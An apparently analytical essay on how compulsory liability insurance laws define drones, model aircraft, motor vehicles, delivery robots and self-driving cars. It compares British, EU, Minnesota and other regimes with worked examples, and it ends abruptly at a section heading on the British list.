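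The EU's basic civil aviation safety statute defines an aircraft as a machine that stays up through reactions of the air, other than reactions against the earth's surface, which excludes hovercraft. An unmanned aircraft is any aircraft that operates autonomously or is piloted remotely, with no pilot on board. Truxal and Scott point out that it may still carry passengers. EASA confirms that the definition includes radio-controlled model planes, helicopters and gliders, with or without a camera. Safety law therefore treats a model as a type of unmanned aircraft, while the insurance regulation exempts models but does not specify how it treats other unmanned aircraft.

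### Three readings of "model aircraft"

Britain kept Regulation 785/2004 when it left the EU. Britain's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) interprets "model aircraft" as any unmanned aircraft that the operator uses only for sport or recreation. Under this reading the aircraft need not be a model of anything, so an ordinary camera drone qualifies when somebody flies it for fun. Pirker's foam glider would not have qualified, although most people would call it a model plane, because he flew it for money.

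This interpretation benefited hobbyists. If the CAA had limited the exemption to scale replicas and club gliders, which is probably closer to what most people understood "model aircraft" to mean in 2004, anyone flying a camera drone in the park would have needed aviation insurance.

The CAA uses a narrower definition of "model aircraft" for safety purposes. Its guidance on the permissions that flying clubs hold, *GM1 Article 16 Definition of a Model Aircraft*, also requires the pilot to steer by direct control, with no automation beyond stabilising the aircraft. A hobbyist's drone that follows a pre-set route by itself is therefore a model aircraft for insurance but not for club permissions.

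EASA takes a third approach, based on weight. It tells operators that they always need insurance for drones above 20 kg, and that they should check national law for lighter drones because most member states require third-party insurance for those too. This advice is practical but omits a possible duty under EU law. If a 2 kg drone that inspects bridges for a fee is not a "model aircraft", Regulation 785/2004 requires insurance for it in every member state, whatever national law provides.

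The British reading is only guidance. The drone flyers' association FPV UK asked the CAA whether volunteers who use drones to search for lost dogs need the insurance that Regulation 785/2004 prescribes, and published the reply in *Does ‘drone SAR for lost dogs’ (searching for lost dogs using drones)*. The CAA's policy team answered in 2022 that its definition of a model aircraft was not enshrined in law and was open to some interpretation. It thought that volunteers who took no payment were not operating commercially.

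The reasoning behind that answer is weak. The regulation defines a commercial operation as one for remuneration or hire, but the duty to insure against harm to third parties applies to all aircraft outside the list of exemptions, whether or not the operation is commercial. If a "model aircraft" is one flown only for sport or recreation, then a volunteer using a drone to look for a lost dog is probably not flying one and needs insurance, even if unpaid. The volunteer would be exempt only if the test were payment rather than purpose.

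The reply also made a more serious error by listing as a key finding that the regulation does not apply to aircraft under 500 kg used for non-commercial purposes. The exemption for those aircraft covers only the risks of war and terrorism. A hobbyist with a heavy model who relied on this finding would fly without insurance that the law requires.

Today the CAA's *Insurance requirements for drones and other unmanned aircraft* says that people must have third-party insurance if they fly for any commercial reason, and that insurance is optional for recreation, sport or a hobby. Its examples of commercial flying include paid photography, surveys and deliveries, but also using a drone for work on a farm and flying one at a school. This category is wider than remuneration or hire, because a farmer who checks her own sheep earns no fee for the flight. The wider category follows from the "sport or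 recreation only" reading. The dog searchers do not clearly belong in either category.

### Four flights under the British rule

Suppose Anna owns a 2 kg camera drone. On Saturday she films her family on a beach, and on Sunday an estate agent pays her £150 to film a house. Her neighbour Ben has built two model aeroplanes, which he flies only for pleasure. One weighs 19 kg at take-off and the other 21 kg.

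| Flight | "Model aircraft" under 20 kg? | Duty to insure | Minimum for third parties | Must include war and terrorism? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anna, 2 kg, for fun | Yes | No | None | No |
| Anna, 2 kg, for a fee | No, because of the fee | Yes | 0.75 million SDR (about £780,000) | Yes |
| Ben, 19 kg, for fun | Yes | No | None | No |
| Ben, 21 kg, for fun | No, because of the weight | Yes | 0.75 million SDR (about £780,000) | No |

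Anna needs insurance for her drone flight on Sunday, at a house for sale, and that insurance must cover terrorism. She needs none for her flight on Saturday, at a beach, although that flight is if anything more dangerous because a beach has more people on it than a front garden.

Ben's 19 kg aeroplane needs no insurance. At 15 metres per second it carries about 2,140 joules of kinetic energy, more than nine times the 225 joules of Anna's drone at that speed. The duty to insure therefore covers the lighter machine and leaves out the one that would hit somebody much harder. If Ben's aeroplane weighed 2 kg more, he would have to insure it, although the same safety rules would apply. *Article 16*, the British Model Flying Association's guide to its CAA permission, gives 25 kg as the limit for members' aircraft.

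If Anna and Ben moved to Germany, which requires liability insurance for drones, they would need a policy for all four flights.

There are reasons to treat Anna's Sunday flight differently. People who fly for money tend to fly more, often close to buildings and strangers because customers want pictures of them. They can also pass the premium on in their prices. A test based on the fee also exempts many people who fly very light drones in empty fields. These are reasons to require commercial operators to insure, but not reasons to exempt a 19 kg hobby aeroplane.

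The fee also matters little under Faure and Li's test of serious damage and insolvency, because a surveying company may well have more assets than a retired model builder. The relevant figure would be how often hobbyists cause serious injuries they cannot pay for, which the British government has not published.

### What the British government found

The Department for Transport's *Insurance for Drones* (2016), an early assessment of the costs and benefits of reform, observed that the drafters of Regulation 785/2004 mainly wanted to protect airline passengers and obviously never meant its references to hijacking and sabotage to apply to someone flying a drone. Some insurers still felt obliged to cover those risks, which could make policies more expensive and complicated.

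The department also passed on a complaint from stakeholders, which it called anecdotal, about policies that people had already bought. They said almost all of these were standard contracts that became void if the operator broke the terms, so the injured person had "no real protection". Drone insurance has no equivalent of the British rules that protect road accident victims in many such cases, and no body like the Motor Insurers' Bureau backs it.

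The Department for Transport's *Insurance for Unmanned Aircraft* (2022) described the legal position as unclear because the regulation neither defines "model aircraft" nor mentions unmanned aircraft. A European Commission study had recommended a definition in 2014, and the CAA had also asked for an amendment. The department decided against issuing more guidance, partly because guidance could not remove the doubt.

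Its other main finding was that the two bodies of law pull in different directions. Britain's safety rules, which it took over from the EU, sort flights into three categories by risk:

- Open: drones under 25 kg, within the pilot's sight and away from people, with no need for prior approval.
- Specific: flights that break one of the open category's conditions, for which the operator needs the CAA's approval.
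- Certified: flights about as risky as crewed aviation, such as carrying passengers.

None of these depends on whether the pilot is paid. The European Commission points out that flying the same drone over a city and over the sea carries different risks. Until the end of 2020, British flying rules, like the insurance regulation, treated commercial flights differently. When the flying rules dropped that distinction, FPV UK warned its members not to assume that anyone could now fly for money, because the insurance regulation still made it.

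People who answered a government consultation in 2021 called the combination confusing. Many wanted insurance to depend on the risk of the flight, including the drone's weight and route. Another large group wanted drones to meet the same standard as commercial aircraft, so that drones would not gain a cost advantage. The two groups would disagree about Anna's paid flight, which carries little risk but competes with helicopter photography.

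How much this matters depends on how many people fall outside the duty. In April 2022 Britain had around 320,000 registered drone operators and pilots. The department used the roughly 7,000 operators in the specific category as a rough count of commercial users, about 2% of the total. The true share is higher because some businesses fly in the open category, but the great majority were still hobbyists. The department expected most hobbyists to stay uninsured unless the law changed, though some have cover through a club or a home contents policy.

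There is less evidence of harm. The department counted 52 near misses between drones and other aircraft in 2021, and 69 high-severity reports out of 334 safety reports in 2020. Police forces received more than 6,000 reports of drone incidents in 2021. These figures show that people misuse drones or lose control of them, but they do not measure how many people were hurt, how large their losses were, or how many went uncompensated. The department did not put a monetary value on the costs or benefits of reform.

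It argued instead from the economics of insurance. If insurance is optional and insurers cannot tell careful flyers from careless ones, they charge everybody the same price. Careful flyers then decide that cover is too expensive, and the remaining customers cost insurers more than they pay. Making everyone buy a policy prevents this by keeping careful flyers insured. The argument is sound in principle, but it is hard to reconcile with the cheap group cover that clubs already sell to hobbyists.

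FPV UK membership includes £5 million of public liability cover for non-commercial flying, which the law does not require below 20 kg. Since April 2024 it has also included commercial cover that complies with Regulation 785/2004, with a limit of £1 million. As a member, Anna would therefore have five times as much cover for non-commercial flights, where the law requires none, as for commercial ones. The commercial limit seems to have been based on the statutory minimum, which is low. In 2015 a House of Lords committee recommended raising that minimum for commercial drones.

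### Changes in 2025 and 2026

Both British assessments favoured letting ministers write drone insurance rules in secondary legislation. Operators still work under the old regulation, which the CAA cites as the standard their policies must meet.

New British drone safety laws took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the CAA's *Updates to Unmanned Aircraft Regulations*. Under the changes described in the *Explanatory Note* to the amending regulations of 2025, anyone who flies a camera drone of 100 grams or more in the open category must now register as an operator. Drones below 100 grams fall outside the product safety rules, and the flying rules no longer apply to enclosed spaces where no uninvolved person is present. The regulations amend the two main safety instruments but not Regulation 785/2004.

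The gap between the two sets of rules has therefore widened. A teenager's parent may have to register as the operator of a 150 gram camera drone but needs no insurance for it. A roofer who photographs gutters with a 90 gram drone is outside the product safety rules but needs £780,000 of cover that includes terrorism. A company that counts stock with a drone in an empty warehouse is not subject to the flying rules, but the insurance regulation has no exception for indoor flights.

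As one possible fix, the Department for Transport considered the CAA's suggestion to raise the insurance threshold from 20 kg to 25 kg so that it matches the open category. This would make the law easier to remember, but unless the reading of "model aircraft" also changed, it would exempt Ben's 21 kg aeroplane and other hobby aircraft at the upper end of the range, which can do the most damage.

The EU is moving towards the same 100 gram threshold. In February, the European Commission's *Action Plan on Drone and Counter Drone Security* (2026) proposed amending the safety rules to extend registration and identification to all drones above that weight. EASA had produced draft text by June. According to DroneXL (2026), a trade news site, the draft would also stop a drone with remote identification from taking off until somebody had entered an operator's registration number. The first changes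 could apply from mid-2028, and the full framework not before 2031.

DroneXL objects that hostile operators will never register, so the change will burden only people who obey the law. This is a fair criticism of a security measure, but it matters less to an injured person, because the likely defendant is a law-abiding hobbyist who lost control, and registration helps to find that person. EU registers already have a field for the operator's insurance policy number, but operators must fill it in only where EU or national law requires insurance.

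The EU has left its member states to differ on that question. In 2014 the Commission committed to assessing whether liability and insurance rules for drones were adequate. A declaration at a 2015 conference in Riga included a warning that "Drone accidents will happen" and a request that states clarify their rules. Truxal and Scott find that three later declarations did not mention liability and that the Commission's 2022 drone strategy neglected it. The Commission's current account of its work under that strategy lists no insurance measures. The strategy is under review, and the European Commission (2026) announced consultations running until 6 September.

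The EASA draft would let operators fly large agricultural drones, up to 750 kg, under standard conditions without an individual risk assessment. A 750 kg drone falls in the second band of the regulation's insurance table, so that band could come into use for drones. Its minimum cover is 1.5 million SDR, or about £1.56 million. Drafters wrote the bands for crewed aircraft, but they seem to fit a drone of this size better than a small one.

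### Minnesota's passenger seats

Minnesota's legislature kept its wide definition of aircraft and fixed the insurance rule. State law defined an aircraft as "any contrivance" for flight in the air, which clearly included models. *Drones are aircraft*, a page from the state's transport department (MnDOT), tells owners that it makes no difference whether they call the device a drone, a remotely piloted vehicle or a model aircraft, provided that it can make controlled flights with no pilot on board.

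An aircraft owner in Minnesota must generally register with the state and show proof of insurance. Minnesota Statutes' *Aircraft Registration and Listing for Taxation* (2025) sets three minimums: $100,000 per passenger seat, for passenger injury and property damage; $100,000 for each injured non-passenger; and $300,000 per accident for all injured non-passengers together. An insurer that cancels a policy must give the department at least ten days' notice, and the registration lapses unless the owner gets another policy. These rules suit a four-seat aeroplane kept for years. When applied to drones, they required per-seat liability limits for a machine without seats, and continuous insurance for something its owner might fly twice a month.

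A 2021 amendment dealt with much of this. Johnson (2022) reported in *Minnesota eases registration requirements for sUAS owners* that hobbyists no longer have to register drones under 55 pounds with the state or prove that they are insured. Kalar had written in 2016 that the department did not register model aircraft, so for some hobbyists the amendment may only have confirmed existing practice. Commercial owners pay $25 a year and are exempt from the $100 aircraft tax. They must show at registration that they can obtain insurance, then insure each flight and keep records, which the department may audit. Small drones made up 1,099 of the state's 7,877 registered aircraft in the 2021 fiscal year, so the misfit affected a sizeable share of them.

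The change lets a wedding photographer buy insurance by the day. But the state no longer learns in advance when cover has lapsed, so an injured person may be the first to discover that there is no policy. The duty to insure now depends on the purpose of the flight, as it does in Britain, so Anna's Saturday and Sunday flights would also be treated differently in Minneapolis. Her minimum cover for injuries would be lower, at $300,000 per accident compared with roughly $1 million under the European regulation.

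The legislature left the definition of aircraft and the dollar limits in place. Drones of 55 pounds or more remain under the ordinary insurance rule, except that the statute now exempts all unmanned aircraft from passenger seat cover. That exemption may have unintentionally removed the requirement to insure against property damage as well. The statute sets the minimums for passengers and property damage in the same phrase, at $100,000 per seat, and its other two minimums cover only injury and death. If so, a commercial operator could insure every flight and keep complete records but have no cover for property damage.

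## Lawnmowers, e-bikes and delivery robots: the definition of a vehicle in compulsory motor insurance

The British government estimated the cost of a mismatch in motor insurance law, though it never did so for the similar mismatch between drones and insurance law. In 2014 the EU's highest court ruled, in a case about a farm accident in Slovenia, that the duty to insure vehicles was much wider than many governments had assumed. Actuaries working for the British government estimated that compliance would cost about £2 billion a year, which became the main argument for an Act that restored the narrower British rule. The EU meanwhile wrote a new definition of "vehicle", which now determines whether a delivery robot needs motor insurance.

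### The 1972 definition and a ladder in Slovenia

The first European motor insurance directive, adopted in 1972, defined a vehicle as "any motor vehicle intended for travel on land and propelled by mechanical power", apart from those on rails. According to its preamble, reproduced in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Damijan Vnuk v Zavarovalnica Triglav d.d* (2014), the directive was meant to end insurance checks at borders. That aim concerned cars and lorries, but the definition had no minimum speed or weight and did not mention roads, so a ride-on lawnmower also fits it. Member states could exempt listed types of vehicle.

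In August 2007, farm workers were storing hay bales in a barn loft when a tractor reversing its trailer towards the barn hit the ladder Damijan Vnuk was standing on, and he fell. He claimed €15,944.10 from the tractor's insurer for non-financial harm. The Slovenian courts dismissed the claim, holding that the compulsory policy covered a tractor as a means of transport but not as a farm machine.

The Court of Justice disagreed, and *The Court clarifies the scope of the protection of victims of accidents* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2014) sets out its reasons. A tractor is still a vehicle when it works as a machine, because the definition does not depend on what the owner is doing with it, and Slovenia had not exempted tractors. The "use" of a vehicle must mean the same in every member state. Because successive directives had strengthened the protection of victims, the Court would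 not assume that legislators meant to exclude people injured by a vehicle in normal use. It held that "use" covers any use consistent with the vehicle's normal function, and left the Slovenian court to apply that test to the farmyard accident.

Schauer expects judges to hesitate before extending a rule that is too narrow. Here the Court hardly had to extend the directive, because the limit to public roads came from national laws.

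Two later cases tested the scope of the ruling. Marson and Ferris, in *A Sledgehammer to Crack a Nut?*, describe a Portuguese woman, Mrs Juliana, who stopped driving because of poor health, parked her car beside her house and let the insurance lapse. Her son took the car without her knowledge, and he and his two passengers died in a crash. The Portuguese guarantee fund paid their families just over €430,000 and tried to recover the money from her. The Court held that a registered car that can be driven needs insurance even when it is parked on private land.

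The other case concerned Maria Alves, who was crushed to death when a tractor slid down a vineyard terrace. The tractor was parked with its engine running to power a herbicide sprayer. The Court held that the tractor was not in use as a means of transport, so the duty to insure did not cover the accident. Compulsory insurance therefore does not necessarily cover every accident a machine causes, even when the machine counts as a vehicle.

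### How the British guarantee fund became exposed

British law was narrower than the directive in two ways. The Road Traffic Act 1988 requires insurance only for a vehicle "intended or adapted for use on roads", and only while somebody uses it on a road or other public place. The Motor Insurers' Bureau's agreement with the government had the same limits.

In June 2013 Michael Lewis, aged 67, was walking on private land in Lincolnshire when a farmer, Dennis Tindale, mistakenly concluded that he had been doing something wrong. According to the Court of Appeal's *Motor Insurers' Bureau v Michael Lewis* (2019), Tindale chased him in an uninsured 4x4 along a public road and a footpath, through a barbed wire fence and into a field, where the car hit and seriously injured Lewis. The Motor Insurers' Bureau accepted that Tindale was liable but refused to pay, because the collision had not happened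 on a road or in a public place.

The Court of Appeal ordered the Motor Insurers' Bureau to pay. Individuals can sometimes enforce a directive that their government has failed to carry out, but only against the state or a body that acts for it. Monckton Chambers' *Court of Appeal holds MIB liable for accident on private land* (2019) explains that the judges held the bureau to be such a body, so it had to make good the government's failure to require insurance on private land. The Supreme Court refused the bureau permission to appeal on 13 February 2020 (Bevan, 2020).

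The bureau now owed compensation for accidents that no British driver had to insure against. Insurers had collected no premiums for them, so the cost would fall on all motorists through the levy that funds the bureau. In principle, it was liable for accidents involving lawnmowers and golf buggies. The vehicle in Lewis's case, though, was an ordinary car that needed insurance on the public road Tindale had just left.

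### What the £2 billion was made of

In *Vnuk Impact Analysis Executive Summary* (2019), Matt Kirkpatrick of the Government Actuary's Department estimated that extending Britain's compulsory insurance to private land and to every vehicle within the directive's old definition would cost motorists and businesses a total of £2,060 million for 2018. The rows below do not add up exactly because of rounding.

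| Policyholders | Extra premiums (£m a year) | Main reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Car owners | 1,227 | Fraud (743) and genuine accidents on private land (484) |
| Motorcyclists | 65 | Fraud (41) and genuine accidents on private land |
| Owners of business vehicles already insured | 105 | Accidents on private land |
| Motor sport competitors | 458 | Injuries to other drivers, spectators and stewards |
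| Owners of other business vehicles, such as forklifts | 198 | Accidents at work sites and farms |
| Owners of mobility scooters, e-bikes, golf buggies, ride-on mowers and similar machines | 8 | New duty to insure |
| Total | 2,060 | |

The figure of £50 per motorist comes from the first row. It is £1,227 million divided among 25 million customers, according to the House of Commons Library's *The cost of motor insurance*. The detailed model in Kirkpatrick (2019), in *Vnuk Impact Analysis Combined Report*, splits it into £19.36 for genuine accidents on private land and £29.71 for fraud. The actuaries therefore expected fraud to make up about 60% of the cost, because insurers' existing checks might struggle with accidents on private land.

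Kirkpatrick assumed that fraud would raise claims by 10%, a figure that did not come from any country's records. An earlier version of the model gave a total of £1,831 million, which fell by 43% with no extra fraud and rose by 62% if fraud raised claims by 25%. The private land figure rested on a similar assumption of 5% more claims. Kirkpatrick advised readers to think in terms of £1 billion to £3 billion. The accounting firm Grant Thornton reviewed the work and found the method reasonable given the available data, but a consultant at PwC, another accounting firm, expected a rise of only £5 to £20 per policy.

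The estimate could also be too low. When courts award a lump sum for future losses, they discount it to allow for investment returns, so a lower discount rate means a larger award. Kirkpatrick used 2.5%, but by August 2019 the rate in England and Wales was −0.25%, a difference he thought could add roughly 20% to the total.

Lawnmowers featured in the political argument but added almost nothing to the estimated cost. Kirkpatrick found no statistics on ride-on mowers, so he assumed that Britain had 6,000, his estimate for Segways, which he had projected from a 2009 newspaper interview. At £16.93 per policy, insuring all the mowers would cost about £100,000 a year. Even with a hundred times as many, the cost would be about £10 million. Requiring insurance for the extra types of vehicle, mainly e-bikes and mobility scooters, on public roads alone would cost £7 million.

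Most of the £2 billion therefore came from where the duty applied, not from which machines it covered. Not all of it was a cost of over-inclusion, because the law exists to compensate people injured by vehicles, and Lewis needed compensation as much as he would have if he had been injured on a pavement. After insurers' costs and profit, the £484 million for genuine accidents would largely have paid for protection that serves this purpose. The clearest waste is the fraud, followed by cover for machines that rarely hurt anybody.

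Britain could have complied more cheaply by exempting the new categories of vehicle and leaving their victims to claim from the bureau, which does not need to make a profit or hold capital as an insurer does. Kirkpatrick estimated that this would cost £281 million a year, or £9.51 per existing policy, before he doubled the motor sport estimate. The estimate for the group containing lawnmowers and golf buggies was 19 pence per policy.

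Parliament could also have replaced Britain's requirement for unlimited injury cover with the EU minimum. Total premiums would then have fallen by £737 million, even with private land included. But about 325 claims a year would have exceeded the limit, and victims or the people who injured them would have had to bear the remaining losses.

### The 2022 Act

When the bill to reverse the ruling passed its last stage, the government's announcement, *Motorists to avoid annual EU price hike thanks to Brexit powers* (2022), used the lawnmower as its example of a machine that would have needed insurance. It said the reversal would spare motorists a possible £50 a year and protect motor sport from collapse, without mentioning that most of the £50 was the assumed cost of fraud. It also noted that people such as farmers could already buy insurance for accidents on their own land.

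The Motor Vehicles (Compulsory Insurance) Act received royal assent on 28 April 2022. According to the Department for Transport's *Motor Vehicles (Compulsory Insurance) Act 2022 Explanatory Notes* (2022), the Act added a section to the Road Traffic Act that confirms the narrower British duty and ends claims against the bureau for accidents outside roads and public places. The Act does not apply to earlier accidents, so Lewis kept his rights, and it does not extend to Northern Ireland.

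The Act did more than solve the lawnmower problem. Someone hit by an uninsured car in a private field now has no claim on the bureau, so any compensation depends on what the driver owns. The department reported that about 94% of the 902 responses to its consultation considered the ruling worse than the existing law, but it is easier to consult people who expect to pay premiums than people who will be injured in future accidents. Craig Carey-Clinch of the National Motorcyclists Council welcomed the relief for motor sport but warned that cancelling the whole judgment could leave gaps where people still needed insurance.

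### The EU's new definition

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2021/2118*, which member states had to apply from 23 December 2023, narrowed the definition of a vehicle but still covers use on any terrain. A machine counts as a vehicle if it can exceed 25 km/h, or 14 km/h for machines over 25 kg, regardless of how many wheels it has. A mower or mobility scooter that cannot exceed 10 km/h falls outside the definition, while an ordinary farm tractor stays inside it.

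The preamble gives three reasons for leaving out smaller machines: they are less likely to cause serious harm, including them would discourage people from buying new kinds of vehicle, and there is too little evidence that they injure people on the scale of cars and lorries. Kirkpatrick's interviews with British insurers also suggest that the risk is lower. One insurer of mobility scooters received claims on about 4% of them each year, nearly all for property damage averaging around £400. It expected about ten injury claims a year, and the largest in two decades was £56,000. An e-bike insurer had paid no significant injury claims. These figures date from 2017 and cover only customers who chose to insure, so they are weak evidence about the faster machines bought since. Quad bikes, by contrast, had led to several large injury claims, and most quad bikes remain within the new definition.

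The directive also excludes motor sport in closed areas if the organiser or another party has insurance covering spectators and other third parties. That insurance need not cover competitors, whose injuries made up much of the British estimate.

The EU definition is a minimum. A member state can require insurance for machines below the thresholds or, without requiring it, let victims of such machines claim from its guarantee fund. It can also open the fund to residents injured abroad by a machine that needs no insurance there. An e-scooter rider may therefore need a policy on one side of a border and not on the other.

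Marson and Ferris object that the amended directive takes protection away from victims. They argue that it reversed the Vnuk ruling and brought EU law close to the British position. European Law Blog's *The Amended Motor Vehicle Insurance Directive* makes the same argument, and adds that drivers who save on premiums may instead pay, as taxpayers, to care for people left without compensation.

The new definition of "use" repeats the Court's main conclusions, including that the terrain does not matter, and the preamble describes it as reflecting the case law, so it is an overstatement to say that it reversed the Vnuk judgment. Mr Vnuk would probably win under the new text too, because reversing a trailer into a barn is transport. If Slovenia had exempted the tractor from compulsory insurance, he could normally have claimed from the guarantee fund.

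The objection is stronger against the provision that lets a state deny compensation from the fund to people injured in places the public cannot enter. A visitor hit by an unregistered truck inside a fenced quarry could then have neither an insurer nor a fund to claim from. Marson and Ferris extend this worry to quarry vehicles that thieves take onto public roads, as happened in the English case of *Lewington*. The text does not support this, because it lets the state exclude only damage inside the restricted area.

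The number of people the provision harms depends largely on what other insurance is in place. Kirkpatrick noted that British employers' liability policies already cover workers injured by forklifts and similar machines, typically up to £10 million. Since workers are also the people most likely to be inside a closed site, those left most exposed are visitors, contractors' families and trespassing children.

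Marson and Ferris also ask whether insurance covers a burger van or mobile library that injures somebody while parked for business. The owner must insure the vehicle, but the compulsory policy may not cover the accident because the vehicle was not being used as transport at the time. The Andrade ruling on the vineyard tractor had already created this problem, and the directive codifies it without specifying when a parked vehicle stops being used as transport.

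### The e-bike ruling

A cyclist on an electric bicycle died some months after a car hit him near Bruges, and the dispute over compensation turned on whether the bicycle was a "vehicle". Belgian law gives automatic compensation to vulnerable road users but not to drivers of motor vehicles, and it uses the directive's definition to tell them apart. A definition wide enough to include his bicycle could therefore have disqualified him from automatic compensation.

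The bicycle's motor assisted the rider, and its "boost" function could take it to 20 km/h without pedalling, but only after the rider had started it with muscle power. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *An electric bicycle is not covered by the obligation to insure* (2023) reports that the judges applied the old definition, which did not specify whether mechanical power had to be the only source. They reasoned that "motor insurance" ordinarily refers to machines such as cars, lorries and motorcycles, and that this kind of e-bike did not appear able to cause comparable harm. The new definition, which was two months from taking effect, explicitly excludes such bicycles.

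The Court's reasoning rests on harm, but the test that legislators adopted rests on the source of power, so the two can give different results. The new definition excludes a cargo bike that requires pedalling, however heavy the bike and its load are, but includes a 30 kg scooter that reaches 15 km/h on its motor alone.

### Four delivery robots

Pavement delivery robots carry goods over short distances. They run only on electric power and have no rider, so whether they count as vehicles depends only on their speed and weight. The energies below are calculated from the weights shown, which exclude cargo.

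| Robot | Which test it meets | Motor insurance under EU law | Energy at top speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60 kg, 6 km/h | Neither | Not required | About 80 joules |
| 60 kg, 15 km/h | Over 25 kg and over 14 km/h | Required | About 520 joules |
| 20 kg, 20 km/h | Neither | Not required | About 310 joules |
| 20 kg, 30 km/h | Over 25 km/h | Required | About 690 joules |

Both robots that need insurance would hit a pedestrian with more energy than either of the two that do not, so for these four the definition matches the potential harm, as far as energy measures it. It works less well for heavy, slow machines, because it has no upper weight limit for anything that cannot exceed 14 km/h. A 300 kg robot with a design speed of 14 km/h carries about 2,270 joules at that speed, more than three times as much as the fastest robot in the table, but EU law does not require motor insurance for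 it.

Cargo creates a similar problem. The threshold refers to net weight, which most naturally means the weight of the empty machine. A 24 kg robot carrying 15 kg of groceries at 20 km/h has about 600 joules of kinetic energy, more than the second robot in the table, but it stays below the threshold.

A robot's top speed is also easier to change than a moped's. The directive does not define "maximum design speed", and an operator may be able to raise a robot's limit from 14 to 16 km/h with a software update. If the software limit counts as the design speed, the operator must hold €6.45 million of cover for injuries once the update is installed. If the motor's physical capability counts, the robot may have needed insurance from the start. Operators, insurers and victims could have reasons to prefer different answers.

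Whether compulsory insurance applies also depends on what the robot is doing. Delivering a parcel is transport, so an accident on the way is covered if the robot is a vehicle. A robot of the same size that is standing still and spraying weeds looks more like the tractor on the vineyard terrace.

### Insuring robots that are not motor vehicles

Below the thresholds, an injured pedestrian has to rely on national law and on whatever business insurance the operator holds. Germany has long required motor insurance for vehicles that can exceed 6 km/h, including many robots that the directive leaves out. Under its Road Traffic Act, the keeper of a motor vehicle is strictly liable for injuries unless the vehicle cannot exceed 20 km/h on level ground. A robot with a design speed of 15 km/h can therefore need insurance even though its victim must prove carelessness before the insurer owes anything.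 Since a reform in 2021, this exemption has not applied to vehicles with an autonomous driving function, as the Act defines it, while they drive themselves. The pedestrian's claim may then depend on whether the robot meets that definition.

Several American states have instead created a separate legal category, the "personal delivery device". Florida's 2017 statute says that such a robot is generally not a vehicle, which takes it out of motor insurance, and requires its operator to hold at least $100,000 of general liability insurance. That minimum covers all of an operator's robots together, so a company with five hundred robots needs no more cover than a company with one. Pennsylvania's 2020 law also set a minimum of $100,000, although it allows robots of up to 550 pounds (about 250 kg) to travel at 25 miles per hour on roads. At that speed, a robot of the maximum weight has about 15,600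 joules of kinetic energy, more than twenty times that of the fastest robot in the table. A separate category lets legislators write an insurance duty suited to robots, but these minimums would cover only a small part of the compensation for a serious head injury.

In South Korea, the duty to insure comes with permission to use the pavement. Under amendments to the country's robot industry statute that took effect in November 2023, outdoor robots of up to 500 kg and 15 km/h may use pavements once they pass a safety certification, and their operators must hold insurance or join a mutual scheme that pays for injuries and property damage. A certified 60 kg robot moving at 6 km/h, which the EU directive leaves out, therefore needs cover in South Korea. That is sensible, because such a robot can injure people without hitting them, for example by stopping in front of a blind pedestrian, who trips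 over it.

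## Self-driving cars: defining a vehicle by what it can do or by an official list

A self-driving car is a vehicle, so it needs motor insurance whatever its speed or weight. But motor insurance normally pays because a person drove carelessly, and a self-driving car can injure somebody when no person has done anything wrong. Several legislatures have therefore given automated vehicles their own liability or insurance rules, and each has had to decide which vehicles those rules cover. American states mostly describe what the vehicle can do, while Britain relies on a list that a government minister keeps.

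### Nevada's definition and its repair

In 2011 Nevada passed the first American statute on self-driving cars. It defined an autonomous vehicle as one that uses "artificial intelligence, sensors and global positioning system coordinates to drive itself" without a human operator's active intervention. This definition was too narrow because it named specific technologies. A driverless car that finds its position by comparing laser scans with a stored map, instead of using GPS, would not qualify.

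The phrase "active intervention" made the definition too broad, because a driver who lets cruise control manage the speed is not actively intervening. A luxury car whose cruise control kept its distance from traffic and used navigation data to slow for bends arguably met every element of the definition. Its owner would then have needed the special licence endorsement that the statute required the state to create.

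In 2013 the legislature rewrote the definition to cover technology that can drive the car "without the active control or monitoring of a human operator". The word "monitoring" is the main fix, since a driver using cruise control must still watch the road. The statute also excludes specific features, including emergency braking, parking assistance, adaptive cruise control and lane keeping, unless they, alone or in combination, allow the car to drive without control or monitoring. The EU's 2026 rule on safety components pairs an exclusion with an override in the same way.

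California's 2012 statute, still the basis of its law, uses almost the same test and a similar list of excluded features. Both states now also refer to the levels of driving automation published by SAE International, an engineering standards body. Only three of the six levels matter here:

- Level 2: the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must supervise it constantly. This is driver assistance.
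- Level 3: the car does all the driving in certain conditions, such as slow motorway traffic, and the driver may look away but must take over when the car asks.
- Level 4: the car does all the driving in certain conditions and can stop safely by itself if something goes wrong, so it needs nobody ready to take over.

The legal category of autonomous vehicle starts at Level 3, which in California affects how much money is available to compensate people injured in an accident. A manufacturer that wants to test autonomous vehicles on public roads must first show that it can pay $5 million in damages, through insurance, a bond or its own funds. The owner of a Level 2 car needs only the minimum cover required of every Californian driver, which since 2025 has been $30,000 for one injured person. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the $5 million is a total for the company, however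 many people its cars injure. But if a single pedestrian suffers a spinal injury, the difference could determine whether anybody pays for long-term care.

### Cars that need watching

An automation level describes how the manufacturer designed a system to be used, and test results cannot change it. In letters to California's regulator in late 2020, Tesla classed the city-street version of its Full Self-Driving software as Level 2 because the driver had to supervise it at all times. The software therefore fell outside the state's rules for autonomous vehicles, despite its name.

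A literal reading of the California statute might have produced a different answer. The test is whether the technology has the "capability" to drive without monitoring, and the statute does not specify how well or for how long. A good driver assistance system can cover many miles without correction, so it has that capability some of the time. But treating every such car as autonomous would bring a very large number of private cars under rules written for test fleets and weaken the message that the driver must keep watching. The regulator's reliance on design is therefore sensible, although it lets a manufacturer choose its category by choosing what it tells drivers to do.

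After a crash, the law treats the person using driver assistance as the driver. If that person was careless, their insurer pays the people they injured. The manufacturer pays only if somebody sues and proves that the product was defective or the company was at fault. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla one-third responsible for a 2019 crash in Florida, in which a driver using its Autopilot system reached for a dropped phone and hit a parked vehicle, killing a young woman standing nearby and injuring her companion. The jury awarded about $243 million against Tesla, including $200 million in punitive damages. The verdict came more than six years after the crash, and few victims have losses large enough to justify such a lawsuit.

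The case is harder when a careful driver could not have reacted in time. If the software suddenly steers the car into a cyclist, the driver's insurer may owe nothing, and the cyclist then has to prove a defect in someone else's complicated software.

### How the British list works

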